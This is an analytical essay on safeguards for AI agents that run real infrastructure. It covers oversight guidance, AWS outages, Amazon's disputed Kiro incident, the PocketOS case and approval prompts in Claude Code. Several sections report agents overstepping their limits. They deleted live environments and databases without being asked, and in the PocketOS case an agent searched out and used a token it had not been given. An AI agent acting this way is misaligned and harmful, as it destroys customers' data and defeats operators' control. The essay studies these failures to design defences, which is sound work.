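In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises companies that run power, water and other essential services on using AI in systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies concluded that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because they are not reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information.

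The agencies did not rule out AI control, but they advised companies to limit it where no human is involved, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also advised setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation. They recommended checking the AI's output against other sensors and keeping operators in practice so they can run the equipment without the AI.

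Google's 2018 design matches the advice on fallback well, but another recommendation less well. In their voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners prefer systems that send data out of the plant without giving the AI a permanent way in. A cloud-based AI that sends new settings every five minutes needs a way in, so the local check also has to protect the plant if someone takes over the AI's connection.

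Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limitations, spot malfunctions and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For a cooling controller, a safe halt requires something else to keep cooling the plant after the AI is disconnected.

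These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in critical infrastructure, as National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

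Article 14 may also cover fewer systems than it appears to. In critical infrastructure, AI counts as high-risk only if it is used as a safety component, and a controller that only saves energy while separate systems provide protection might not qualify. An agent that manages a company's ordinary servers would usually fall outside the high-risk category too, so the company still decides whether to give it a stop button and a safe state to stop in.

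## Amazon: a mistyped command in 2017 and an AI agent in 2025

The cooling AI that Luo and colleagues built could change a setting only a little at a time. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, added a similar limit to one of its tools after an engineer mistyped a command in February 2017 and brought down a storage service that many companies relied on. In December 2025, AWS had a much smaller interruption while an engineer was using an AI agent. This time, the main remedy it announced was review by a colleague.

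### One wrong input

Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3) stores files for other companies' websites and apps. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the S3 team was investigating why its billing system was slow on 28 February 2017. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, an authorised team member followed an established playbook and ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing used. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed more servers than intended.

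Those servers supported two other subsystems. The index records the location of every object in the region, so S3 cannot read, list, save or delete anything without it. The placement subsystem chooses where to put new objects, and it needs the index to work. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart.

AWS designed S3 to lose servers with little effect on customers, and staff had routinely removed capacity since the service began. But nobody had fully restarted either subsystem in the larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since then. The restart and its safety checks took longer than AWS expected. By 12:26 p.m. customers could begin to read and delete files again, and S3 was back to normal at 1:54 p.m., 4 hours and 17 minutes after the command.

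King (2017) reported that the outage disrupted products such as Slack and Trello, along with several of AWS's own services. For the first two hours, AWS could not update its public status page properly because the software for editing it also depended on S3.

This was a slip, and the permissive tool carried out the command as typed.

### A slower tool with a floor

AWS wrote almost nothing about the engineer. It concluded that the tool had let staff remove too much capacity too quickly, so it changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity. AWS also began checking its other operational tools for similar safeguards, and brought forward work to split the index into smaller parts that would recover faster.

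Suppose a subsystem has 100 servers and needs at least 70. An engineer means to remove 6 but types 60. Without safeguards, 40 servers remain and the subsystem fails. A rate limit of two servers a minute gives people time to notice the error. If the engineer notices after five minutes, only 10 servers are gone. If nobody notices, an enforced minimum of 70 servers stops the removal after 15 minutes, or the tool can reject the whole command at the start.

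AWS expected these changes to prevent a wrong input from causing a similar event. That is plausible, because the floor depends on how many servers would be left, not on who typed the command or why. Someone could still remove 20 of the wrong servers, but the subsystem should survive that. Someone also has to know the true minimum and raise the floor as the service grows, much as the stock exchanges had to keep revising their thresholds.

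When several agents use the same tool, it has to count all their requests together. Suppose 71 servers remain and two agents each ask to remove one at the same moment. If the tool checks both requests before it acts on either, both pass and 69 servers remain. This is a race condition, like the fault in the Therac-25. To avoid it, the tool has to check the count and reserve the removal in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

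### The Cost Explorer interruption

Kiro is a coding agent that AWS launched in July 2025. In February 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked it to a 13-hour interruption the previous December. According to the newspaper's account, as reported in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Kiro make changes to a system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources and settings on which the system ran.

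According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. Employees described another incident, involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a reply published on 20 February, Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. The event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customer contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had used a role, or set of permissions, that was broader than expected. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro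 Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, AWS also pointed out that Kiro asks for authorization before any action by default, and that users configure what it may do.

Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. That addresses the claim about AWS but leaves open whether an AI tool contributed to an incident elsewhere in the company.

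| Question | *Financial Times* account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| What failed? | AWS cost management features | Cost Explorer in one of two regions in mainland China |
| How long? | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| What did the agent do? | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | AI tools were involved, but by coincidence |
| What access did it have? | The operator's permissions | The engineer's role was too broad |
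| Did a second person approve? | No approval was needed | Peer review for production access became mandatory afterwards |

Both sides therefore accept that the interruption happened, that AI tools were involved, that the engineer had too much access and that AWS added mandatory peer review afterwards. They disagree about whether the agent's role matters. Amazon's public reply did not address the report that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment.

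Amazon was right to object to any impression of a major outage. The incident made a spending report unavailable in one region for 13 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an incident two months earlier that lasted slightly longer, about 14 and a half hours. The earlier one was far more serious because it affected a widely used database service and the equipment that distributes network traffic in Northern Virginia.

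### Permissions sized for a person

Companies often give engineers more access than their daily work needs so that nobody has to wait for permission in an emergency. They can tolerate this partly because engineers rarely use all of it. An engineer who could delete a live environment would probably hesitate, and wonder who was using it and how long it would take to rebuild. This caution is an unwritten limit, narrower than the one set by the permissions. An agent given the same permissions does not inherit the engineer's caution, though its training may supply some.

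Deleting and recreating an environment can be sensible on a test system, where it can be quicker than finding the fault and inconveniences nobody, but on a live system it leaves customers without service until the rebuild is finished. If the newspaper's account is right, Kiro made a rule-based mistake, and a request to confirm the environment's name would not have stopped it.

The engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a database holding years of course material through a similar confusion between live and disposable systems. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) reports that Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish live systems from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased the live ones. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He blamed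 himself for letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes, which had removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion.

A role designed for a person is also designed for human speed, so giving the same role to many fast agents multiplies the errors, as in the earlier calculation of expected harmful actions.

The direct remedy is to give the agent its own role, with only the permissions that the task needs and that the engineer also has. An agent repairing Cost Explorer might be allowed to read logs and change settings but not delete the environment, which the engineer could still do by hand. With a separate role, anyone reading the logs can also tell whether the engineer or the agent acted. The permission limits fail if the agent finds a more powerful credential elsewhere, as one did at PocketOS, the subject of the next section.

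### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, with or without AI, or with a manual action. This is correct as a claim about access, since a person or a simple script with that role could have deleted the same environment. The 2017 outage is good evidence for Amazon's argument, because a properly authorised human using a playbook caused much more disruption. Narrowing the role would protect against deletion by a person, a script or an AI agent.

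However, the argument shows only that other operators could cause the failure, not that they would do so equally often. Suppose an engineer faced with this kind of fault would delete the live environment in one case in 1,000, and an agent in one case in 100. The role would permit either of them to delete it, but giving the role to the agent would be ten times as risky.

Those numbers are invented, and the real ones are not public. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no rates. The two incidents the newspaper reported do not establish a rate either, because nobody outside the company knows how many changes its agents made safely.

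If Kiro did choose the deletion, the interruption required both that choice and an overly broad role that allowed it. Preventing either would have prevented the interruption, so "user error" covers only half of the cause. Leveson and Turner similarly criticized accounts that blamed the Therac-25 accidents on a single fault.

When an engineer mistyped a command in 2017, the error was obvious, but AWS chose to fix the tool that ran it. That contrast is a stronger objection to Amazon blaming user error for the 2025 incident than the one The Decoder raised. The Decoder thought the explanation awkward because Amazon had introduced the safeguards only after the incident, but companies can sensibly add safeguards after a human error, as AWS did in 2017.

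A year after the interruption, AWS's chief executive gave a reason to treat agents differently from other tools. Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports that Matt Garman told the company's annual conference that an error rate of 0.1 percent over 1,000 steps leaves only about a 35 percent chance of success. The exact figure is slightly higher:

**P(no error in 1,000 steps) = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37**

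The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the job, which is too pessimistic for an agent that can notice and repair some of its errors. Garman was also launching a product to solve the problem. But the point about long runs is sound, and it applies much less to a person who checks the result every few steps.

### Peer review or a floor?

A colleague who heard that an agent was about to delete a live environment would probably have objected. Two-person approval is valuable because the second person can question a plan that no rule anticipated. It might have worked less well in 2017, when the plan was fine and a reviewer would have had to spot one wrong input in a familiar command. Many participants in the hospital simulation described earlier missed that kind of detail.

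A minimum-capacity check might have stopped both failures. Deleting a live environment takes its capacity to zero, so a tool that enforced a minimum would have blocked the deletion. AWS promised in 2017 to check its other tools for similar safeguards. Amazon has not explained how the December deletion was possible, so it is unclear whether the tool had no such check or the agent used a route that the check didn't cover.

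For this plan, the tool could also have a more precise interlock that blocks deletion of a live environment until a replacement is running and has passed its tests. The company would pay for two environments for a while, and someone would still have to copy over any data that existed only in the old one.

| | Rate limit and capacity floor | Approval by a second person |
|---|---|---|
| Stops best | Removing too much, for any reason | Bad plans that a colleague can recognise |
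| Misses | Harm that does not reduce measured capacity | Small errors in familiar commands, and whatever a hurried reviewer overlooks |
| Cost | Engineering work once, then upkeep; slower removals | Two people's time for every change, and a wait |
| With many agents | Still works if the tool counts all requests together | Needs more reviewers or quicker reviews |

The last row matters most as companies use more agents. Suppose fifty agents each propose two changes an hour to live systems, and a proper review takes five minutes. The 100 changes would need 500 minutes of review every hour, enough to occupy more than eight people full-time. A single reviewer would have 36 seconds for each change. The section on Claude Code describes what happens to people's attention when they face a stream of such requests.

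Amazon already uses agents in larger numbers than this. In *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator*, Goldberg (2026) describes how thousands of autonomous agents wrote all the code for AWS Emulator, a program that imitates AWS services on a local computer. Writing code is safer than changing a live system. But if 1,000 agents each requested one live change a day, reviewing the changes at five minutes each would take about 83 hours a day.

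Review of AI-written code already seems to be under strain. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had stopped reviewing its code. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, described AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have crashed the company's live database. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, nearly 30 percent of senior engineers, the people a company would most want as reviewers, reported that correcting AI output used up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17 percent of junior developers.

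What the second person approves also matters. Amazon called its remedy "mandatory peer review for production access", and The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent. If a colleague reviews every change, the arithmetic above applies. If the colleague only approves the start of a session, review takes much less work, but the agent can then take hundreds of actions that nobody else has seen. In either case, the engineer who started the agent should not count as the second person, and the reviewer needs to see the commands as well as the agent's description of them.

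A company can combine the two remedies by using floors and rate limits for routine changes and having a person review the others, such as deletions of live environments. If only two of the 100 changes in an hour need review, the reviewer spends ten minutes on them and has reason to take each request seriously.

### The retail outages of March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, including one that left customers unable to check out or see prices for six hours. According to the *Financial Times*, an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents. In a note obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president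 responsible, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the website.

The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the reset as a temporary measure covering about 335 systems, such as ordering and payments. Fortune (2026) reported that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

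Amazon disputed much of this in a second public correction, which Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* dates to 11 March. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI. The accounts may be partly compatible, since extra friction for every change to a critical system would not apply only to those engineers.

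The wiki incident shows a limit of restricting what agents may do. The engineer made the change, so restricting the AI tool would not have prevented it. A check on the change itself would have applied whether a person or an AI tool suggested it. Amazon's explanation also supports such a check, since it said that its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. AWS had reached a similar conclusion about its server-removal tool nine years earlier.

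### Rules outside the agent

In December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that controls an agent's access to its tools. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) presents it as a response to the delays of human review, which leaves agents constantly waiting for people. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Greenlight blocks every tool and network destination the company has not allowed. It then checks each tool call against approved policies. The checks run outside the agent's software, so the agent cannot change them.

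A language model drafts the policies from documents such as a company's procedures and security standards, and people approve the drafts. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical logic, to find conflicting rules and ways the agent could reach resources it should not. Teams can also get an early estimate of a new rule's false-block rate by seeing which past calls it would have blocked.

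A proof covers only the rule as written, so a rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover other spellings. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), the analyst Frank Dickson points out that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. The proof also assumes that tools accurately report what they did. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, adds that the protection depends on every relevant action passing through the gate.

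Greenlight could have blocked the December deletion if Kiro had no way around it and someone had already thought to write a rule against deleting live environments. The 2017 floor required less foresight, because AWS only had to know how many servers each subsystem needed, not every way it could lose them.

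## PocketOS: a database deleted in nine seconds

In the Amazon case, Kiro reportedly worked with its operator's permissions. At PocketOS, a small software company, an agent found a credential that nobody had given it and used it to delete the live database. Car rental firms use PocketOS for reservations, payments and customer records, and PocketOS stored their data with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

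The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. The next day PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. They largely agree about what the agent did but disagree about the credential.

### From a staging task to a deleted database

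1. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Cursor. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers try out changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, so it could not log in to something it needed.
3. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that holds a service's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
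4. It searched for a token, a string of characters that shows a request is authorised, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains.
5. It sent one request to Railway's API, the programming interface through which other software controls a customer's services. The request contained the token, the operation "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the production volume, which held the live data.
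6. The volume's backups went too, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

Crane says this took nine seconds. He alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later it still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

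Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on Sunday. Railway then restored the data within 30 minutes, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Abdelwahab explained that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. The data had therefore survived all weekend, but PocketOS could not recover it without help from the right person at Railway.

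### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. Crane took this as a confession, but a model answers such a question by writing a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, and that explanation may not match the computation that led to the deletion. The agent's output from before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane's post includes only the command.

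The text attributes the deletion to a guess that it would affect only staging, which is at least possible. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", the volume in one environment. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer, meirelon, examined the API in August and found no operation for deleting a single instance. An agent could therefore have meant to delete the staging copy but sent a request that also covered production. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab confirms that this happened.

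The confession is more useful as a record of the rules, because the model could copy those from its instructions. Crane found them consistent with his project's rules and Cursor's own. One rule, in capital letters, was never to guess. Another was never to run destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the agent seems to have broken the first rule and the evident purpose of the second, but not the second's wording.

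### One deletion with an undo and one without

Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, whereas someone who deleted it in the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services, would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

| What the customer deletes, and how | Before 24 April 2026 | After Railway's changes |
|---|---|---|
| A volume, in the dashboard | 48 hours to undo | 48 hours to undo |
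| A whole project, by typed command | 48 hours to undo, since early April | 48 hours to undo |
| A volume, through the API | Immediate and permanent | 48 hours to undo |

The second row comes from Railway's *Changelog #0284* (2026), published three weeks before the incident. Railway was adding the undo one interface at a time, starting with those that people used most. Crane told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop". Railway's dashboard is an example, since the delay protected people who clicked a button there but not software that sent the equivalent request.

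Another customer had already lost a database through the same gap. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same location. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, the customer deleted the wrong one through the API. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The employee cited the documentation's warning that the deletion was permanent, but did not mention disaster backups.

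So Railway's support staff knew about the gap. Yet when Crane reported his loss, Cooper replied, according to Crane, that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". The company had treated the first report as a customer's mistake with a documented feature. AECL and Knight Capital also had earlier warnings and did not follow them up widely enough.

The deletion request was in Railway's public instructions for managing volumes, where an agent or a programmer would naturally look. Cooper and Abdelwahab both called it a "legacy" endpoint, which makes it sound more obscure than it was.

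Other hosts have the same gap. Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that a deletion through its API cannot be undone. NetApp's storage systems normally keep a deleted volume in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours. The storage system is a better place for the undo, because every interface has to go through it to delete anything.

### The dispute over the token

Crane complained that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway had four levels of access and that this token had the broadest. He wrote that the right level existed but that the process for creating a token did not make clear which one to choose.

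Railway's *Public API* settles part of this. Customers can create three types of token in the dashboard: one for everything in their account, one for a single workspace and one for a single environment within a project. Crane was therefore wrong that tokens could not be limited by environment. He was right about operations, because none of the three can be restricted to changing domains. (The fourth level is a login for outside apps, with permissions that the user approves.)

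A token limited to the staging environment should have prevented the deletion. But Crane's company wanted the token for managing its services' web domains, probably in production, and a production token would presumably have allowed volume deletions there too. Even the narrowest token that suited the job may have been too broad, so Railway's reply addresses only part of the complaint.

DigitalOcean (2024), another cloud host, had made tokens limited by operation generally available two years earlier, with permissions as specific as updating a firewall. Railway's customers had asked for something similar, including one in the thread *API Token Read Only Access* who wanted a read-only token for "a little more peace of mind" when using AI agents. In January, Railway (2026) had itself described customers copying tokens between websites and hoping they had set the permissions correctly.

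Broad token access remained a problem after the incident. Railway's *Access groups* describes a newer feature that controls which projects each person can reach, but the groups don't restrict workspace tokens, which can reach every project. Railway advises treating such a token as administrator access.

### What Railway changed

Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that volume deletions through the API would now wait 48 hours. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups, so both are protected for two days. But Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. After the delay, one deletion can therefore still remove both the volume and its backups, a common-cause failure that loses the data unless the customer keeps a copy elsewhere or Railway can restore it from its disaster backups.

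Abdelwahab recommended that agents use a separate Railway connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and wrote that an agent using it could not "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent can misuse a permitted tool. The connection also doesn't help if an agent finds an old token on the same computer and calls the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did. Railway's "Guardrails" feature, which Cooper promoted after the incident, had two policies at the time. Both restricted exposing services to the public internet, so neither would have blocked a deletion.

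### What each check could have caught

| Place for a check | What it could have stopped | What that required |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The decision to delete a volume, or to use a token found by chance | A model that reliably stops and asks when it cannot log in |
| Written instructions | The same two decisions | Rules about all deletions and all borrowed tokens, and a model that follows them |
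| Permission checker | A deletion that the task did not call for | Knowledge of the task and of where the token came from |
| Tool or interface | Deletion of a volume in use | A gate in Railway's API that checks whether a running service depends on the volume |
| Credentials | Any deletion with this token | A token limited to domains |
| Undo | Permanent loss | Someone who notices within 48 hours |

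The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Neither a permission checker given only that command nor a person looking at an approval prompt could have told whether the volume was in staging or production. To catch the mistake, either would have had to look up the volume or know that the user had never requested a deletion.

Crane argued that destructive operations need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His first example was typing the volume's name, which an agent can easily do. His other examples, approval by text message or email, are better as long as the agent has no access to the phone or mailbox. Crane also noted that Cursor advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems, but did not explain why they failed here. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented when Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent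 that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

The gate in the fourth row would probably have saved PocketOS but not the customer of 13 April. That customer's database was already down, and deleting one of the two volumes was a reasonable way to repair it, but no rule about volumes in use could have identified which one to delete. An undo feature would have worked in both cases.

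Railway did limit the rate of requests, to 10,000 an hour for customers on its Pro plan. The deletion needed only one.

### Soft deletion as a delayed pause

Because a soft delete moves the pause to after the action, the right length for the window depends on how soon somebody misses the data. Suppose that someone who has not yet noticed is equally likely to notice in each following hour. Then:

**share of wrong deletions noticed too late = e^(−window ÷ average time to notice)**

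| Average time to notice | 12-hour window | 48-hour window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 14% | 0.03% | Practically none |
| 1 day | 61% | 14% | Practically none |
| 1 week | 93% | 75% | 1.4% |

Forty-eight hours is plenty of time to notice that a live database is missing, because customers report it at once, but it is poor protection for an archive that somebody opens once a month. Weekends make the problem worse, since a window that opens at 4 p.m. on a Friday closes at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

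People also have to know that the undo exists. After an accidental deletion on 5 May, a reply to shawn-gay (2026) in *Postgres DB Recovery* pointed to a restoration link that Railway had emailed. In July, another customer did not know about the emailed link and tried to recover a volume by reattaching it. The customer lost a development database, although the system was designed to prevent such losses (Anonymous, 2026, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*).

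A caller can also mistake a pending deletion for a failed one. The customer who examined the API in August had repeatedly sent deletion requests for one volume. Each request returned a success response, but the volume stayed in the list because it was in its 48-hour retention window, which the response omitted. An agent in the same position might keep retrying or look for a more forceful command. The customer suggested a response saying that the volume was queued for deletion and retained for 48 hours, which would help an agent as much as a person.

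Soft deletion also has a drawback. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on the free plan could not install a replacement service because the deleted volume still counted towards the storage limit, and Railway offered no way to remove it early. This is annoying for someone who is sure they want the data erased, but an "erase now" command available to the agent would again let it delete data permanently. A company that needs such a command should require a different credential for it.

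### An agent that may act only if it can undo

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built undo into the agent's own system. Their system, STRATUS, is a group of AI agents that repair faults in cloud services without human help. Its software rejects any action that has no corresponding undo, or converts it into an action that does. For example, instead of deleting a file, it moves the file to a backup volume.

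The agents work in batches of up to 20 commands. Before each batch, the system records the current state and a severity score μ:

**μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines**

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each problem counts. After the batch, the system keeps the changes only if the score μ is no higher than before. Otherwise it reverses the commands, starting with the latest. In one example, an upgrade raises the score from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the system keeps the changes. When a faulty upgrade ends at 30, the system reverses it and the score returns to 15.

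The researchers tested STRATUS with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped little when each attempt started in the mess left by the last one. Undo therefore made the agent more capable as well as safer, which gives companies a commercial reason to build it. But the test covered only thirteen problems, and *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that the evidence for such practices still comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

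STRATUS would have refused the PocketOS deletion or made it reversible if its rules had recognised the command as destructive. Chen, Pan and colleagues concede that the rules may not catch every such command. The severity score can also miss a destructive deletion. Deleting a live database sets off alerts and raises the score, but deleting an unused archive does not affect it. STRATUS would then leave the deletion in place, and the data would survive only as long as the backup copy did.

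The guarantee also depends on only one agent changing the system at a time. In a busy company, customers and other agents keep adding data, and restoring an earlier state could erase what they added.

### What undo cannot reach

Restoring a database does not restore the other systems that depend on it. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected it to take weeks to reconcile the records. Getting the full data back on Sunday presumably helped, but it came too late for the people at the rental counter on Saturday morning.

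Payments, messages and disclosures can also have effects that cannot be undone. A company can refund a mistaken payment, but the customer may already have missed the rent. It can correct an email with a second one, but people may already have read the first. If an agent publishes a password, changing it prevents further use, but there is no similar fix for publishing a patient's diagnosis. Chen, Pan and colleagues list interactions with outside systems among the things their undo may not handle.

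For these actions, the delay has to come before the effect. A mail system can hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, and a finance department can release payments once a day after someone has checked the list. This works like a soft delete, because the agent finishes its part immediately and a person can still cancel. The wait also holds up urgent messages and payments, so some need a faster route with a person's approval. Disclosures are harder to hold back because an agent can reveal a secret by including it in a search query, so it is safer to keep the secret out of the agent's reach.

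### Other reported deletions

In an earlier case, in July 2025, an AI coding service from Replit deleted the contents of a customer's database without permission. The Information mentioned the incident in a report on companies adapting their recovery products for agents. One of them, Rubrik, was testing a kind of undo button.

Later reports describe similar failures, though the strength of the evidence varies. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) describes how a developer lost data in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 reportedly mistook a production database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data.

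In September a developer alleged that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* and Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) both covered the allegation.

The allegation is unconfirmed and comes only from the developer, who has since deleted the Reddit post. If it is accurate, even a user who was watching and reacted within ten seconds would have lost more than 4,000 files.

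The cause of an October deletion is disputed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to a production server had deleted a finished season of the competition show *The Challenge*. The broadcaster TV4 investigated and instead blamed "the human factor". In either case, the backup system also failed, and the editors had to re-edit the whole season from the raw footage.

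## Claude Code: approval by people and approval by a classifier

Undo works only after a deletion. Before an agent acts, a company can have a person answer an approval prompt or let a permission checker decide. Claude Code offers both, and during 2026 Anthropic made the permission checker the default. In Anthropic's own test, the checker stopped 89 percent of dangerous commands, while people stopped 14 percent. But when outside researchers gave the agent loosely worded requests, the checker approved more than half of the actions that went beyond the intended scope. Both results are probably right, because they measure different errors.

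### How people answer approval prompts

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Users approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

Users could approve 97 percent of commands and still be reading them. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Users may also reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than unsafe, so the gap between 3 and 39 percent probably overstates how much more carefully they look for danger in plans.

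Users' settings are better evidence that people get tired of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules let any program in a language such as Python run, which is almost the same as allowing everything, because the agent can write the program itself. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts.

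The prompts also give people very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, while previews of file changes and summaries of plans give people much more to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them the user had turned approvals off, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. The reports cover only accidents, so they don't show how often an approved command does harm.

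Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes are not much more careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 64 percent of whom said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote and 67 percent among the rest, which was not a significant difference. Reviewing the code does not make up for approving a command unread, because a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

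Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not heard of one. The difference persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the approval prompts, so the most capable agents may get the least review. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

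Past approvals are therefore a poor guide to what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A system that treated each click on "allow" as permission for similar actions later would be relying partly on approvals people gave because they were tired.

### How auto mode decides

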